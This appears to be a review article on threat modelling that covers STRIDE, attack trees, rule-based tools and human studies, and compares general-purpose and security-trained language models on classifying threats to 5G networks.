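# Threat modelling with general-purpose language models: how well they find threats compared with specialist tools

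## What threat modelling is and how its results are scored

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, from a system's design, what an attacker could do and what the system's builders should do about it. Teams ideally do this before much code exists, when the design is still easy to change. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, sorts the techniques by four questions in its *Threat Modeling Project*: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did that well enough. Researchers call answering the second question threat elicitation, and for years people did it by hand or with rule-based tools. General-purpose language models, which have no special training in security, can now produce lists of threats too, and several research groups have tried to measure how good those lists are.

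### Threat, vulnerability and exploit

Suppose a small online shop has customers log in with an email address and a password, keeps accounts and orders in a database, and uses an outside company to handle card payments. One threat to this shop is that a customer reads other customers' orders. Anyone can identify this threat from a description of the shop, before any code is written. If the shop goes live with an order page that never checks whose order it is displaying, the missing check is a vulnerability, a specific flaw in the built system that makes the threat possible. A program that uses the missing check to collect orders is an exploit.

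One threat can have several vulnerabilities behind it. For example, an unprotected backup of the database would expose the same orders as the faulty page. A threat can also have no vulnerabilities behind it, if the builders did everything right. It still belongs in the threat model, because somebody has to keep the defence in place.

In *The threats to our products*, Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) made nearly the same distinctions, but they also counted accidents as threats. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, uses the terms less strictly. It dates some vulnerabilities to the design phase, so a bad design decision can count as one before the system is built. The stricter usage, which keeps "threat" for designs and "vulnerability" for built systems, makes it easier to see what a given test measured.

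### From a diagram to a list of threats

Analysts usually start with a data flow diagram (DFD), which shows a system's external entities, processes and data stores, with arrows for the data that flows between them. The shop has two external entities (the customer and the payment company), two processes (one for logins, one for the catalogue and checkout) and two data stores (one for accounts, one for orders). The customer's email address and password flow to the login process, which looks them up in the account store. The customer's order flows to the checkout, which sends the amount to the payment company and gets a confirmation back. The checkout then writes the order to the order store and later shows it to the customer.

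Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, also recommends showing trust boundaries, which separate areas that deserve different levels of trust. The shop has one between the customer's browser and its own servers, and another between its servers and the payment company. Data that crosses a boundary may need checking before the shop relies on it.

The most common way to get from the drawing to a list of threats is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg set out in their 1999 article. They wrote it for an internal Microsoft journal, and according to Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, it stayed out of public view for more than a decade. The name stands for six categories of threat. Shostack (2007), in *stride chart*, written while he was helping Microsoft's product teams with their threat models, paired each category with the security property that it violates.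 Applied to the shop, the pairs look like this:

| Category | Property at stake | A threat to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in as another customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | A customer alters the price of an item on its way to the checkout |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no record to prove otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer reads other customers' orders |
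| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests makes the checkout unusable |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary customer gains an administrator's powers |

Shostack recalls that Microsoft had earlier asked its teams to brainstorm, and found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure. That structure, STRIDE, has two variants, which *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compares. In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst goes through each element of the diagram and asks which categories apply to it. In STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst goes through each exchange between elements, such as the checkout sending an amount to the payment company.

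Even the toy shop has more than a dozen elements, so checking each against six categories would take over seventy questions, although reference charts rule out some combinations. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), which compares threat modelling methods and proposes a new one, lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's known weaknesses. He adds that the categories leave out who the actor is and whether they had permission. It is therefore easy to overlook a shop employee who is allowed to issue refunds and issues them to a friend.

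The categories also overlap. An intruder who impersonates the administrator gains the administrator's powers, so the same event fits under both spoofing and elevation of privilege. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a university textbook chapter, gives that example and treats the overlap as harmless because one fix often deals with both. The overlap is more of a problem for a researcher who marks answers against a key with one correct letter per threat. The chapter also notes that none of the six letters covers physical harm, although a configuration error in a medical device could injure a patient. Microsoft recommends STRIDE to novices but warns that it may miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would catch.

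### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works down. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The root is the goal, opening the safe, and below it are the ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place. Each of these can have its own branches. Most branches are alternatives (OR nodes), but some are steps an attacker must combine (AND nodes). For example, to overhear the combination, a thief has to listen in *and* get the owner to say it aloud.

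Once the tree exists, the analyst can attach costs to the leaves and carry them upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child:

cost(OR) = min(cost of each child)

An AND node costs the sum of its children:

cost(AND) = sum(cost of each child)

In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the defender pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the attacker's minimum cost rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead.

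Beyer observes that an attack tree helps only after the analyst has thought of the attacker's goal, so he uses STRIDE to find threats and trees to explore the prominent ones in depth. Schneier advised handing the tree to another person, letting them add to it, and repeating the process, possibly for months. He conceded that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

### Why a design and its code need different tests

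In *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws*, a report from a workshop of software security specialists, Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014) distinguish bugs, which are mistakes in code, from flaws, which are mistakes in design. They argue that flaws are behind many breaches and that the field has given them less attention than bugs.

Suppose the shop's designers decided that the customer's browser would add up the basket and send the total to the checkout. A customer could then change the total and buy a laptop for a penny. A search for coding errors could miss this, because the programmers may have implemented the design correctly. The mistake is visible on the diagram, where the total that the shop relies on comes from the customer's side of a trust boundary.

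A sound design can also be implemented incorrectly. For example, a shop's design may require an ownership check on every order page, but a programmer forgets it on one of them. No diagram of the design will show the missing check. A threat modeller can correctly write "customers may read each other's orders" about this shop and every other shop with accounts, without knowing which shop has the flaw.

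A threat modeller may also have only a drawing and a few pages of prose about a system that does not exist yet. There is nothing to run, so a person has to judge whether a threat is plausible. By contrast, someone looking for flaws in code can point to a line and often settle an argument by running the program. Static analysers (programs that check code without running it) and fuzzers (programs that run software on many generated inputs) both need something that has been built. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older article for developers, describes a further problem at the design level: threats often appear only when someone connects systems that were safe separately, because connecting them breaks the assumptions behind each one. One example is a component from a closed office network that ends up on the internet.

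So a language model that is good at spotting errors in code may still read a diagram poorly, and a convincing list of threats is weak evidence that the model has any skill with code.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers mostly borrow their scores from other fields where a program has to find things. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct. Recall, or coverage, is the share of real items that the tool reported. If the shop has 20 real threats and a tool lists 50, including 15 of the real ones, its precision is 30% and its recall is 75%.

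- Precision = 15 / 50 = 30%
- Recall = 15 / 20 = 75%
- F1 = 2 × (0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 + 0.75) ≈ 43%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An ordinary average would give 52.5%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a tool cannot get a good F1 just by listing every possible threat.

An F1 score doesn't show whether a tool's errors are mostly wrong entries or missed threats, though. A second tool might list only 10 threats, 9 of them real. Its precision would be 90%, its recall 45% and its F1 60%, well above the first tool's F1, but it would miss 11 of the shop's threats where the first tool missed 5. Which tool a team should prefer depends on whether it would rather read through 35 wrong entries or miss 6 more real threats.

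People's results show the same spread. Mbaka and Tuma had 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, apply STRIDE to the design of a home monitoring system. Two teams each found seven correct threats, but one had a single wrong entry, for a precision of 0.87, while the other had 63, for a precision of 0.10.

Part of such a gap can come from the marking. Mbaka and Tuma counted an entry as wrong if it lacked a description or a stated assumption, and at least one team in each half of the experiment had submitted long lists of bare category names. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, was more lenient. Of the 27 threats one team documented, the researchers accepted 12 and set aside 15 as too vague to judge. They didn't count those 15 as errors, so the team's precision was a perfect 1. Counting them as wrong would have lowered it to 12 out of 27, or 44%. Precision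 figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both treated vague entries the same way, and language models can produce any number of such entries.

### The missing answer list

The worked example assumed a total of 20 threats, but nobody knows the total for a real system. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* that the number of valid threats to a system has no theoretical upper limit. The count also depends on how finely threats are divided. "An attacker steals customer data" could be one threat to the shop, or one for every store and flow that customer data passes through. Without a complete list, recall has no true denominator. Precision is also uncertain, because a reported threat that matches nothing on the researchers' list may be a mistake or a valid threat they overlooked.

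Most studies use an expert's list as a substitute. For instance, *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools built on language models with the threats that human threat modellers had documented. The advantage of this method is that it tests a tool against what a competent person would produce. But experts miss things, disagree with one another and work at different levels of detail, as Adamov and colleagues point out. They also adopt one point of view without meaning to. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the models classified one threat to a 5G network differently from the answer key because they classified it from the network's point of view and the key was written from the user's.

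An incomplete list can distort the scores considerably. Suppose the 20 threats in the worked example were one expert's list, and 10 of the tool's 35 "wrong" entries were real threats that the expert had overlooked. The tool's true precision would be 50%, not 30%. Its true recall would be 83% (25 of 30) if the expert missed only those ten, but 50% (25 of 50) if the expert and the tool had both missed another 20, and the measured scores would be the same in both cases.

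Adamov and colleagues at the Blekinge Institute of Technology and Ericsson in Sweden used the other substitute, a set of flaws known to be in the system. They chose two applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities for training and testing. AzureGoat is a cloud system with 7 known vulnerabilities in the set they scored, and VulnBank is a mock bank with 63. The threat modelling tools received only architecture diagrams, data flow diagrams and descriptions. An expert then marked each known vulnerability as covered if at least one threat on the tool's list described it or the condition that would let someone exploit it. The score is the share of known vulnerabilities covered.

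These vulnerabilities are not a matter of opinion, which is an advantage over an expert's list. However, the score is only a kind of recall. It does not penalise false or irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every textbook threat would score very well. Someone must also still judge whether a broadly worded threat describes a particular vulnerability. AzureGoat has 7 vulnerabilities, so one such judgement changes the result by 14 percentage points.

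The applications may also have been in a language model's training data, since both are public. The researchers renamed them to reduce that risk, which probably helps, although the architecture stayed recognisable. The method also scores threats identified from a design by their overlap with flaws in the finished product. If the builders properly guarded against a threat, there is no matching vulnerability, so a tool gets no credit for finding it, even though a good threat model would include it.

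Researchers who test tools on code also work with incomplete lists of known flaws, and some account for this in their scoring. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) counts a match with a known flaw only after a human has confirmed it, and counts every unmatched finding as a false alarm, even if it is a real flaw. The study therefore reports its recall as a lower bound and the burden of false alarms as an upper bound.

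## What specialist threat modelling tools and human analysts achieve

Before language models, a team could list the threats to its system by running a rule-based tool over a system diagram or by working through STRIDE itself. Researchers have counted how many threats people identify correctly and how many they miss. Some of the most useful evidence about the tools comes from practitioners who had to read the output.

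### How a rule-based tool works

Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool is a free program in which the user starts by drawing a data flow diagram from ready-made shapes. Some shapes are general, such as a process or a data store, and others are more specific. For example, a data flow can be HTTP, which is unencrypted, or HTTPS, which is encrypted, and HTTP should produce more threats. The user can also fill in properties, such as whether a web application sanitises its input (removes anything that a computer might run as code).

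The tool then compares the diagram with its threat library, a stored set of threats that each come with a rule for when to list them. As Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* explains, a rule has an "include" condition, which puts the threat on the list, and an "exclude" condition, which keeps it off. The conditions can refer to the source and target of a data flow, to their properties, or to a trust boundary that the flow crosses. One rule in the default library covers cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in someone else's browser:

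- Include if the target is a web server OR a web application
- Exclude if the target sanitises its output AND its input

Suppose the designers of the online shop draw the checkout as a web application. The customer's order flows into it, so the include condition is true, and the tool lists the threat unless the designers have set both properties to "Yes". The tool relies only on the diagram, so if someone wrongly sets both, it omits a real threat.

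The last step is the report, which fills placeholders in the library's text with the names of the source and target, so the shop's report would include "checkout" wherever the designers had used that name. Each entry has a STRIDE category, a priority, a description and a state, such as "not started" or "mitigated". Selecting a threat in the program highlights the part of the diagram it belongs to, according to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool feature overview*, and the user can change the threat's priority.

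Many of these tools' strengths come from this mechanism. The same diagram and library always produce the same list of threats, so a team can change the design, run the tool again and see which threats the change added or removed. The tool applies the same rules to the fiftieth data flow as to the first. Every component in the report is also in the diagram, whereas a language model may include components that aren't.

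The main drawback also comes from relying on a library of rules, because a threat with no rule never appears. The shop employee who issues refunds to a friend would be listed only if somebody had already thought of that kind of abuse and written a rule for it. Users have been able to add their own threat definitions since the 2014 version, as Rains announced in *New Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool 2014 Now Available*. Otherwise they have to wait for Microsoft to add them. One 2018 update, for example, added shapes for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and the threats that go with them, according to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool releases 71509112*.

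### Interactions, elements and other inputs

The 2014 version also changed how the tool generates threats. Earlier versions used STRIDE-per-element, and Rains called the switch to STRIDE-per-interaction a big improvement. (Four years later Microsoft (2018) was still advertising "STRIDE per Element" as a feature, but rules about a source and a target describe an interaction.)

OWASP Threat Dragon, a free and open-source rival to Microsoft's tool, suggests threats for one element at a time. In the original version, the user selects an element and accepts or ignores each threat the tool suggests, according to OWASP's documentation. The tool suggests nothing for elements the user marks as out of scope. For the shop's payment step, Microsoft's tool would list threats to the exchange as a whole, while Threat Dragon would list threats to the checkout, the payment company and the data flow under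 separate headings.

The version of Threat Dragon tested also matters. When its developers moved it to a new web framework, they left out some features, including the automatic suggestions for each element. In *add threats by element for STRIDE/LINDDUN/PLOT4ai/CIA/DIE*, El-Bohy describes a project to restore these suggestions.

Some other tools don't require the user to draw a diagram. With pytm, the user describes the system in Python code, and the program generates a data flow diagram, a sequence diagram and a list of threats, according to OWASP. Threagile works similarly from a structured text file. The maker of IriusRisk, a commercial product, keeps extending its library and added over 50 components in the March 2026 release. IriusRisk merged with ThreatModeler, another commercial tool, in January 2026, according to the IriusRisk blog.

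### A hundred threats to one vaccination system

*STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025) ran Microsoft's tool on a real online immunisation system, where people record their vaccinations and look up their family's records. The system is not large. Its core is a server and a database, which exchange data with a mobile app, a website, a provincial health repository and an outside notification service.

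The tool listed 102 unmitigated threats. The researchers discarded one because it concerned login data that they had put out of scope. Of the 101 that remained, 31 concerned a single asset, the immunisation records. They warn that such tools can produce a "threat explosion", in which many of the threats do not apply to the system but somebody still has to check each one. Beyer lists the same weakness for STRIDE itself. The list also doesn't show how easily an attacker could carry out a threat or how much harm it would do.

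To find that out, Jawad and colleagues turned to attack trees. They rated each basic step in an attack as having a low (0.1), moderate (0.5) or high (0.9) likelihood, and combined the ratings up the tree:

P(AND) = product of the children's probabilities

P(OR) = 1 − product of (1 − each child's probability)

For the immunisation records, this gave 0.1 for repudiation, 0.34 for spoofing, 0.88 for tampering and 0.99 for denial of service. These scores help to sort a long list, but they are less precise than they look because they all come from a three-point scale. With the OR formula, a category can also score higher simply because the analysts thought of more ways to attack. Four moderate alternatives give 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, while a single one gives 0.5. Experts did all of this work after the tool had finished.

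The figure of 102 measures only length, not the tool's precision or recall. Other researchers have estimated those by running the tool and language models on the same design.

### What practitioners could act on

In an earlier study, *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024) looked at what practitioners could use in threat modelling reports. They asked 15 practitioners, including nine software engineers and four security experts, to read two reports on an online immunisation system, one from Microsoft's tool and one from Threat Dragon.

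Readers got more from Microsoft's report than from Threat Dragon's. Its entries described threats to this particular system and appeared below a snippet of the diagram. They often named a technology that the reader could look up. One participant saw an entry about a weakness in single sign-on and immediately knew what the problem was. In Threat Dragon's report, 102 of the 133 threats were generic (the match with the other study's 102 is a coincidence). A generic entry might be titled "A generic tampering threat" and have a description that added almost nothing. The report also contained some more detailed threats, but these came after so many generic ones that six of the 15 readers never noticed them.

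Microsoft's report put advice on fixing a threat in the same field as the description, and four participants missed it because they were looking under "justification". Some threats came with no advice, and participants thought a reader could take this to mean that no fix was necessary.

Neither report helped readers decide where to start, because Microsoft's tool had given every threat "high" priority and Threat Dragon had given every threat "medium". One participant searched the Threat Dragon report for the word "high" and found nothing. Some readers looked instead for the part of the system with the most threats, which was easier in the Threat Dragon report, which groups threats by component. The researchers suggest that users name their most important security objective at the start. For a medical system that might be confidentiality, and the tool could then list information disclosure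 threats first.

All 15 considered both reports a decent starting point but said it would be hard to make concrete security decisions from either. With only Microsoft's report, six would have been "adequately confident" in a decision and another six "partially confident". With only Threat Dragon's report, nine would have been partially confident at most.

This was a small study of mostly young practitioners, nine of them 25 or under, and it used an old version of Threat Dragon. More importantly, it measured how useful the threats seemed, but didn't test whether they were correct or whether any were missing. A specific but wrong threat might have seemed as useful to these readers as a specific and correct one. This matters for language models because they easily produce specific-sounding text.

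### What people find with STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) gives the most detailed figures on the correctness and completeness of human threat modelling. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science applied STRIDE, without any software tool, to a system for publishing digital newspapers. They worked in teams of three to five, with about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of known threats arranged as trees. They started in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home.

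In the first two years, the system did not yet have any security mechanisms. The ten teams produced an average of 1.8 valid threats per person-hour, counting the time spent drawing the diagram but not the time spent writing up the threats. Writing them up took about as long again, which brought the rate down to 0.9. On average, 19% of the threats a team reported were incorrect, and the team missed 64% of the threats it should have found.

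In the third year, four teams analysed a version with authentication and authorisation added. Their diagrams were over three times as large, and their rate dropped to 0.5 valid threats per hour, although with only four teams the drop was not statistically significant. Error rates were similar, as 24% of the threats they reported were incorrect and they missed 69% of the real ones.

Teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 valid threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more valid threats. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, and Scandariato and colleagues suspect that these teams better understood what the task involved. Most students found STRIDE easy or moderately difficult, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

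The teams also did worse in some categories than in others. For repudiation, they reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, often because the description was too vague to judge. For denial of service, they overlooked almost three times as many threats as they found. The researchers had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams, who did not consistently miss any particular threat. Checking every element exhaustively would have given an average of 214 threats per diagram, although STRIDE allows analysts to treat similar elements as one.

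The researchers counted a catalogue entry as "overlooked" if it applied to the system but had no example in the team's report. A rule-based tool loaded with the same catalogue could therefore get almost perfect recall just by printing all of it. So the 64% is good evidence that students don't work through a long checklist completely, but weaker evidence that they would miss the threats that matter most.

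The exercise also improved the teams' security requirements, which these scores don't measure. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams had written requirements for who could access what, and had assumed that some form of login existed. Afterwards they added requirements for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that time out and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. The researchers treat this as a preliminary observation, since it comes from the same four teams.

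Two controlled experiments have compared STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction, the same choice that separates Threat Dragon from Microsoft's tool. The original, from 2018, had 110 students in teams of three to five. In their replication, Mbaka and Tuma used pairs instead and allowed about half the time. They reported these averages for the two experiments:

| Experiment | Variant | Precision | Correct threats per team-hour |
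|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2018) | Per element | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Original (2018) | Per interaction | 0.58 | 3.27 |
| Replication (2022) | Per element | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Replication (2022) | Per interaction | 0.43 | 3.57 |

Which variant did better changed between the experiments, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, but could not show that they were. The evidence on recall is less clear because the replication did not measure it. Mbaka and Tuma write that the original found a significant difference in recall, but *Finding Security Threats That Matter* describes an experiment comparing the same two variants as finding none. This evidence gives a team little reason to choose a tool based on which variant it uses.

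The rates in the table are for whole teams. Dividing them by the typical team size gives between 0.8 and 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, close to what Scandariato and colleagues found in their first two years. The tasks and marking differed, so the agreement is only rough, but one or two correct threats per hour seems a reasonable expectation for one beginner.

Professionals probably do better than students, although there is much less data on them. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* reports very high accuracy among industrial practitioners and cites a separate case study of 25 practitioners with a similar result. Some of the gap may come from the industrial study's lenient marking of vague entries. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) notes from earlier experiments that experts also seem to cover the STRIDE categories more evenly, while non-experts concentrate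 on tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. A language model that outperforms students is therefore not necessarily better than a security specialist.

### How organisations use the tools

Students in these experiments had complete documentation and a deadline, whereas working teams often lack both documents and time. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 security staff at seven large organisations, in sectors such as finance, transport and energy. They took place between August 2022 and February 2023, so they describe threat modelling just before language models came into wide use.

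Participants mostly used threat modelling tools to draw simple diagrams, and otherwise generally avoided them during sessions. They said Microsoft's tool needed a lot of input before it produced anything useful. One participant didn't want to tire a team with questions such as which version of an encryption protocol it was using. Developers also needed security expertise to interpret the output, and without it they might disregard the results. Another participant said the tools made it hard to include business logic, the rules about what a system should let people do. One worried that automatically opening a work ticket for each threat would create ten thousand tickets.

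These organisations followed a much looser procedure than the one in the experiments. Someone from the security team met with the developers, the product owner and an architect, and they used STRIDE to prompt discussion, often without going through it systematically. They usually stopped when nobody could think of any more threats or when they had covered the whole diagram. They could spend much of a session getting the diagram right, because the existing documentation was almost never up to date. A rule-based tool depends on that diagram even more than people do, because people can ask each other what is missing.

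The participants thought going through the process was worth more than having a detailed threat model at the end, because developers learned to think about what could go wrong. They also described one case in which threat modelling during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack. The participants may have been more enthusiastic than most, since Verreydt and colleagues recruited them through the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which sponsored the research, and asked for people directly involved in threat modelling.

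They still complained that security teams were too small to support every development team, and that a backlog of high-risk applications meant they often modelled systems that were already live. Teams rarely went back to a threat model after a system had changed. One participant thought that developers who had seen threat modelling once could do it themselves, except for the last 5%, which took a security expert. Whether anyone then fixed the problems it found depended largely on the team and its product owner, and systematic follow-up was generally lacking.

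## Choosing a model: general-purpose or trained for security

A team with too few security specialists may want a language model to help with its threat modelling, and first has to pick one. Most models are general-purpose, but some companies and universities train a general-purpose model further on text from one field. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes how Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B this way. Cisco started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and continued training it on a curated collection of security documents.

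Models of this size are tiny by current standards, but a company can run them on its own computers. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) points out that many companies cannot send sensitive security data to an outside provider, and that the safety restrictions on commercial models can hinder legitimate security work.

Researchers have mostly tested whether security training helps by giving models threats to sort or questions to answer. These tasks are easier to mark than a list of threats the model has come up with itself.

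### Sorting threats to a 5G network

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, by two researchers at Carleton University in Canada, tested five general-purpose models on six threats to 5G mobile networks from the researchers' earlier work. The models were Sonar, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to decide which STRIDE categories each threat belonged to. A threat could belong to several of the six categories, so each model made 36 yes-or-no decisions.

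The researchers prompted each model in four ways, with or without four worked examples and with or without web search. Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither to 71% with both, and the best model averaged 72% across the four ways. But 22 of the 36 labels in the answer key are "no", so a model that never chose any category would have scored 61%.

The worked examples also made the test easier than it should have been. One of the six test threats was a "bidding down" attack, in which a malicious base station makes the network use weaker security. One of the four examples was a bidding down attack on a different part of the network, and the correct answer for both was the same three categories. Given the examples but no web search, all five models classified the test threat perfectly, but they may have copied the example's answer.

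Some of the models' errors are debatable. The answer key classifies eavesdropping as information disclosure, but also as spoofing and tampering, because an attacker could replay the traffic later. Nearly all the models chose only information disclosure, and the researchers conclude that models tend to miss such second-order threats. However, when an attacker impersonates the part of the network that registers phones, the key lists only the resulting information disclosure, while every model chose spoofing. A security specialist could reasonably have chosen spoofing too. The researchers acknowledge that their classification may not be the only valid one.

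### The same threats with security-trained models

The Carleton group then used the same six threats to compare general-purpose models with specialised ones in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026). They tested eight small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four were general-purpose Llama models. One was a version of Foundation-Sec-8B that Cisco had trained to follow instructions. The other three came from Tele-LLMs, a family of Llama models that other researchers had trained further on telecommunications standards, research papers and web pages.

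Varying the prompt and the way the models generated text gave 52 configurations. The best score went to a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, with worked examples in the prompt. It chose 11 correct labels and 7 wrong ones, and missed 3:

- Precision = 11 / (11 + 7) ≈ 61%
- Recall = 11 / (11 + 3) ≈ 79%
- F1 = (2 × 11) / (2 × 11 + 7 + 3) = 68.75%

For comparison, ticking every category for every threat would find all 14 true labels and add 22 wrong ones:

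- Precision = 14 / 36 ≈ 39%
- Recall = 14 / 14 = 100%
- F1 = (2 × 14) / (2 × 14 + 22) = 56%

The best of the 52 configurations beat the strategy of ticking every box, which scores an F1 of 56%, by about 13 percentage points. Only eight configurations beat it at all, and all eight used 8-billion-parameter models with worked examples. The five larger models in the 2025 test also scored below it, averaging an F1 of 52% without examples or web search. In one configuration, the 1-billion-parameter Llama nearly followed this strategy, ticking 29 of the 30 boxes for the five threats on which it gave usable answers.

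The 2026 test was easier than the 2025 test in one way. In 2025 the models received only the name of each threat, whereas Pourhanifeh and colleagues gave them a description, and some descriptions nearly state the answer. The description of eavesdropping, for example, mentions information disclosure, spoofing and tampering, which are the three categories in the answer key. The worked examples, including the bidding down attack, were the same in both tests.

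### The penalty for unusable answers

Small models often failed to give a usable answer. Some returned nothing, wrote code or invented categories outside STRIDE. Others named one category but gave an explanation that fitted another. None of the models' answers ever indicated uncertainty.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues left these answers out of the ordinary F1 and then lowered the score in proportion to how common they were:

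Penalised F1 = F1 × (1 − share of invalid outputs)

With worked examples, the smallest telecom model gave valid answers for only two of the six threats. On those two it had three correct labels, one wrong and one missed, for an F1 of 75%, the highest in the study. The other four answers were invalid, so its penalised F1 was 75% × (1 − 4/6) = 25%.

The penalty is a reasonable way to stop a model from scoring well by answering only a few questions. But it combines empty answers with wrong categories, which a team would handle differently. Software can detect an empty answer and ask again, while a wrong category looks just like a right one.

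### Did the security training help?

Foundation-Sec-8B and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B share an origin, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of Cisco's training. The table gives their penalised F1 scores in each setting. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next piece of text, while sampling adds some randomness. The researchers therefore ran each question ten times when sampling and generally kept the categories that appeared in at least half the runs. A chat template is the formatting a model was trained to receive around a user's message.

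| Decoding | Worked examples | Chat template | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | No | Yes | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| Greedy | No | No | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| Greedy | Yes | Yes | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| Greedy | Yes | No | 68.8% | 49.0% |
| Sampling | No | Yes | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Sampling | No | No | 43.4% | 48.0% |
| Sampling | Yes | Yes | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Sampling | Yes | No | 64.7% | 37.8% |

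Each model won four of the eight comparisons. Foundation-Sec did worst when it was given worked examples without the chat template, and many of its answers in that setup were invalid. With the template, which chat software normally applies automatically, it won three of the four comparisons. But it led those three by 4 to 7 points, and a single label can change a score by about 4 points.

The telecom models did worse, even though the threats came from their own field. They scored higher than their general-purpose counterparts in only 3 of the 12 comparisons where both received plain text without a template.

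Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that specialised training alone is not enough. They suggest that, for sorting threats, working out a threat's consequences and following the instructions seem to matter as much as knowledge of security. This seems plausible, but a test this small can't confirm it. Because the test used only six threats and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it is also very weak evidence about the far more capable frontier models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with those models.

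### Where security training improves scores

Companies that train security models report much clearer gains, mostly on questions about known vulnerabilities and attacks. In one common test, CTIBench-RCM, the model reads a description of a vulnerability and must pick, from a public catalogue, the type of weakness that caused it. The version of Foundation-Sec that Carleton tested beat its general-purpose counterpart on this test, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025). *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 75.3% for a later version that reasons before it answers, 22 points above the general-purpose Llama of the same size and 7 points above one with about nine times as many parameters.

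Levi and colleagues at IBM trained four security models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, that beat their general-purpose counterparts by an average of 7 to 14 points across nine security tests. The gains were 16 to 31 points on CTIBench-RCM but no more than 1.4 points on CyberMetric, a security quiz on which the general-purpose models already scored around 90%. The largest model lost about one point on that quiz.

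*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these projects, also reports large gains. The team used a language model to rewrite security documents as textbook chapters, questions and explanations, then trained models on the results. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7% on a set of security tests, up from 48.6% for the general-purpose Qwen model of that size. At 32 billion parameters, the average rose from 54.6% to 63.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, a small general-purpose model, averaged 61.2% with its reasoning mode off.

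These companies tested their own products, although Ovadia and colleagues removed training text that overlapped with the test questions. The training material and the tests also draw on the same public catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques. This is a more important limit, because a model that has studied those catalogues should do better on questions about them. Ovadia and colleagues describe their results as evidence of better security knowledge and analysis, but caution that the results don't show the models are ready for live security work.

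Microsoft researchers tried security training on a larger model and got mixed results. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o further on the company's own security data and tested it on tasks from the daily work of threat intelligence analysts, who collect and interpret reports about attackers. The trained version was slightly better than the ordinary GPT-4o at deciding how urgent an incident was (60% correct, up from 57%), but worse at identifying attack techniques in a report, where its precision fell from 28% to 24%. When searching the web for more information about an incident, it found 0.4 useful pages on average, down from 3.5.

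Its profiles of attackers seemed to improve greatly, from 1.5 to 4.0 out of 5 for relevance, but this result needs checking. The published scores for these profiles match those of a different model, o3-mini, to within a thousandth of a point on all six criteria, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### What the knowledge tests ask

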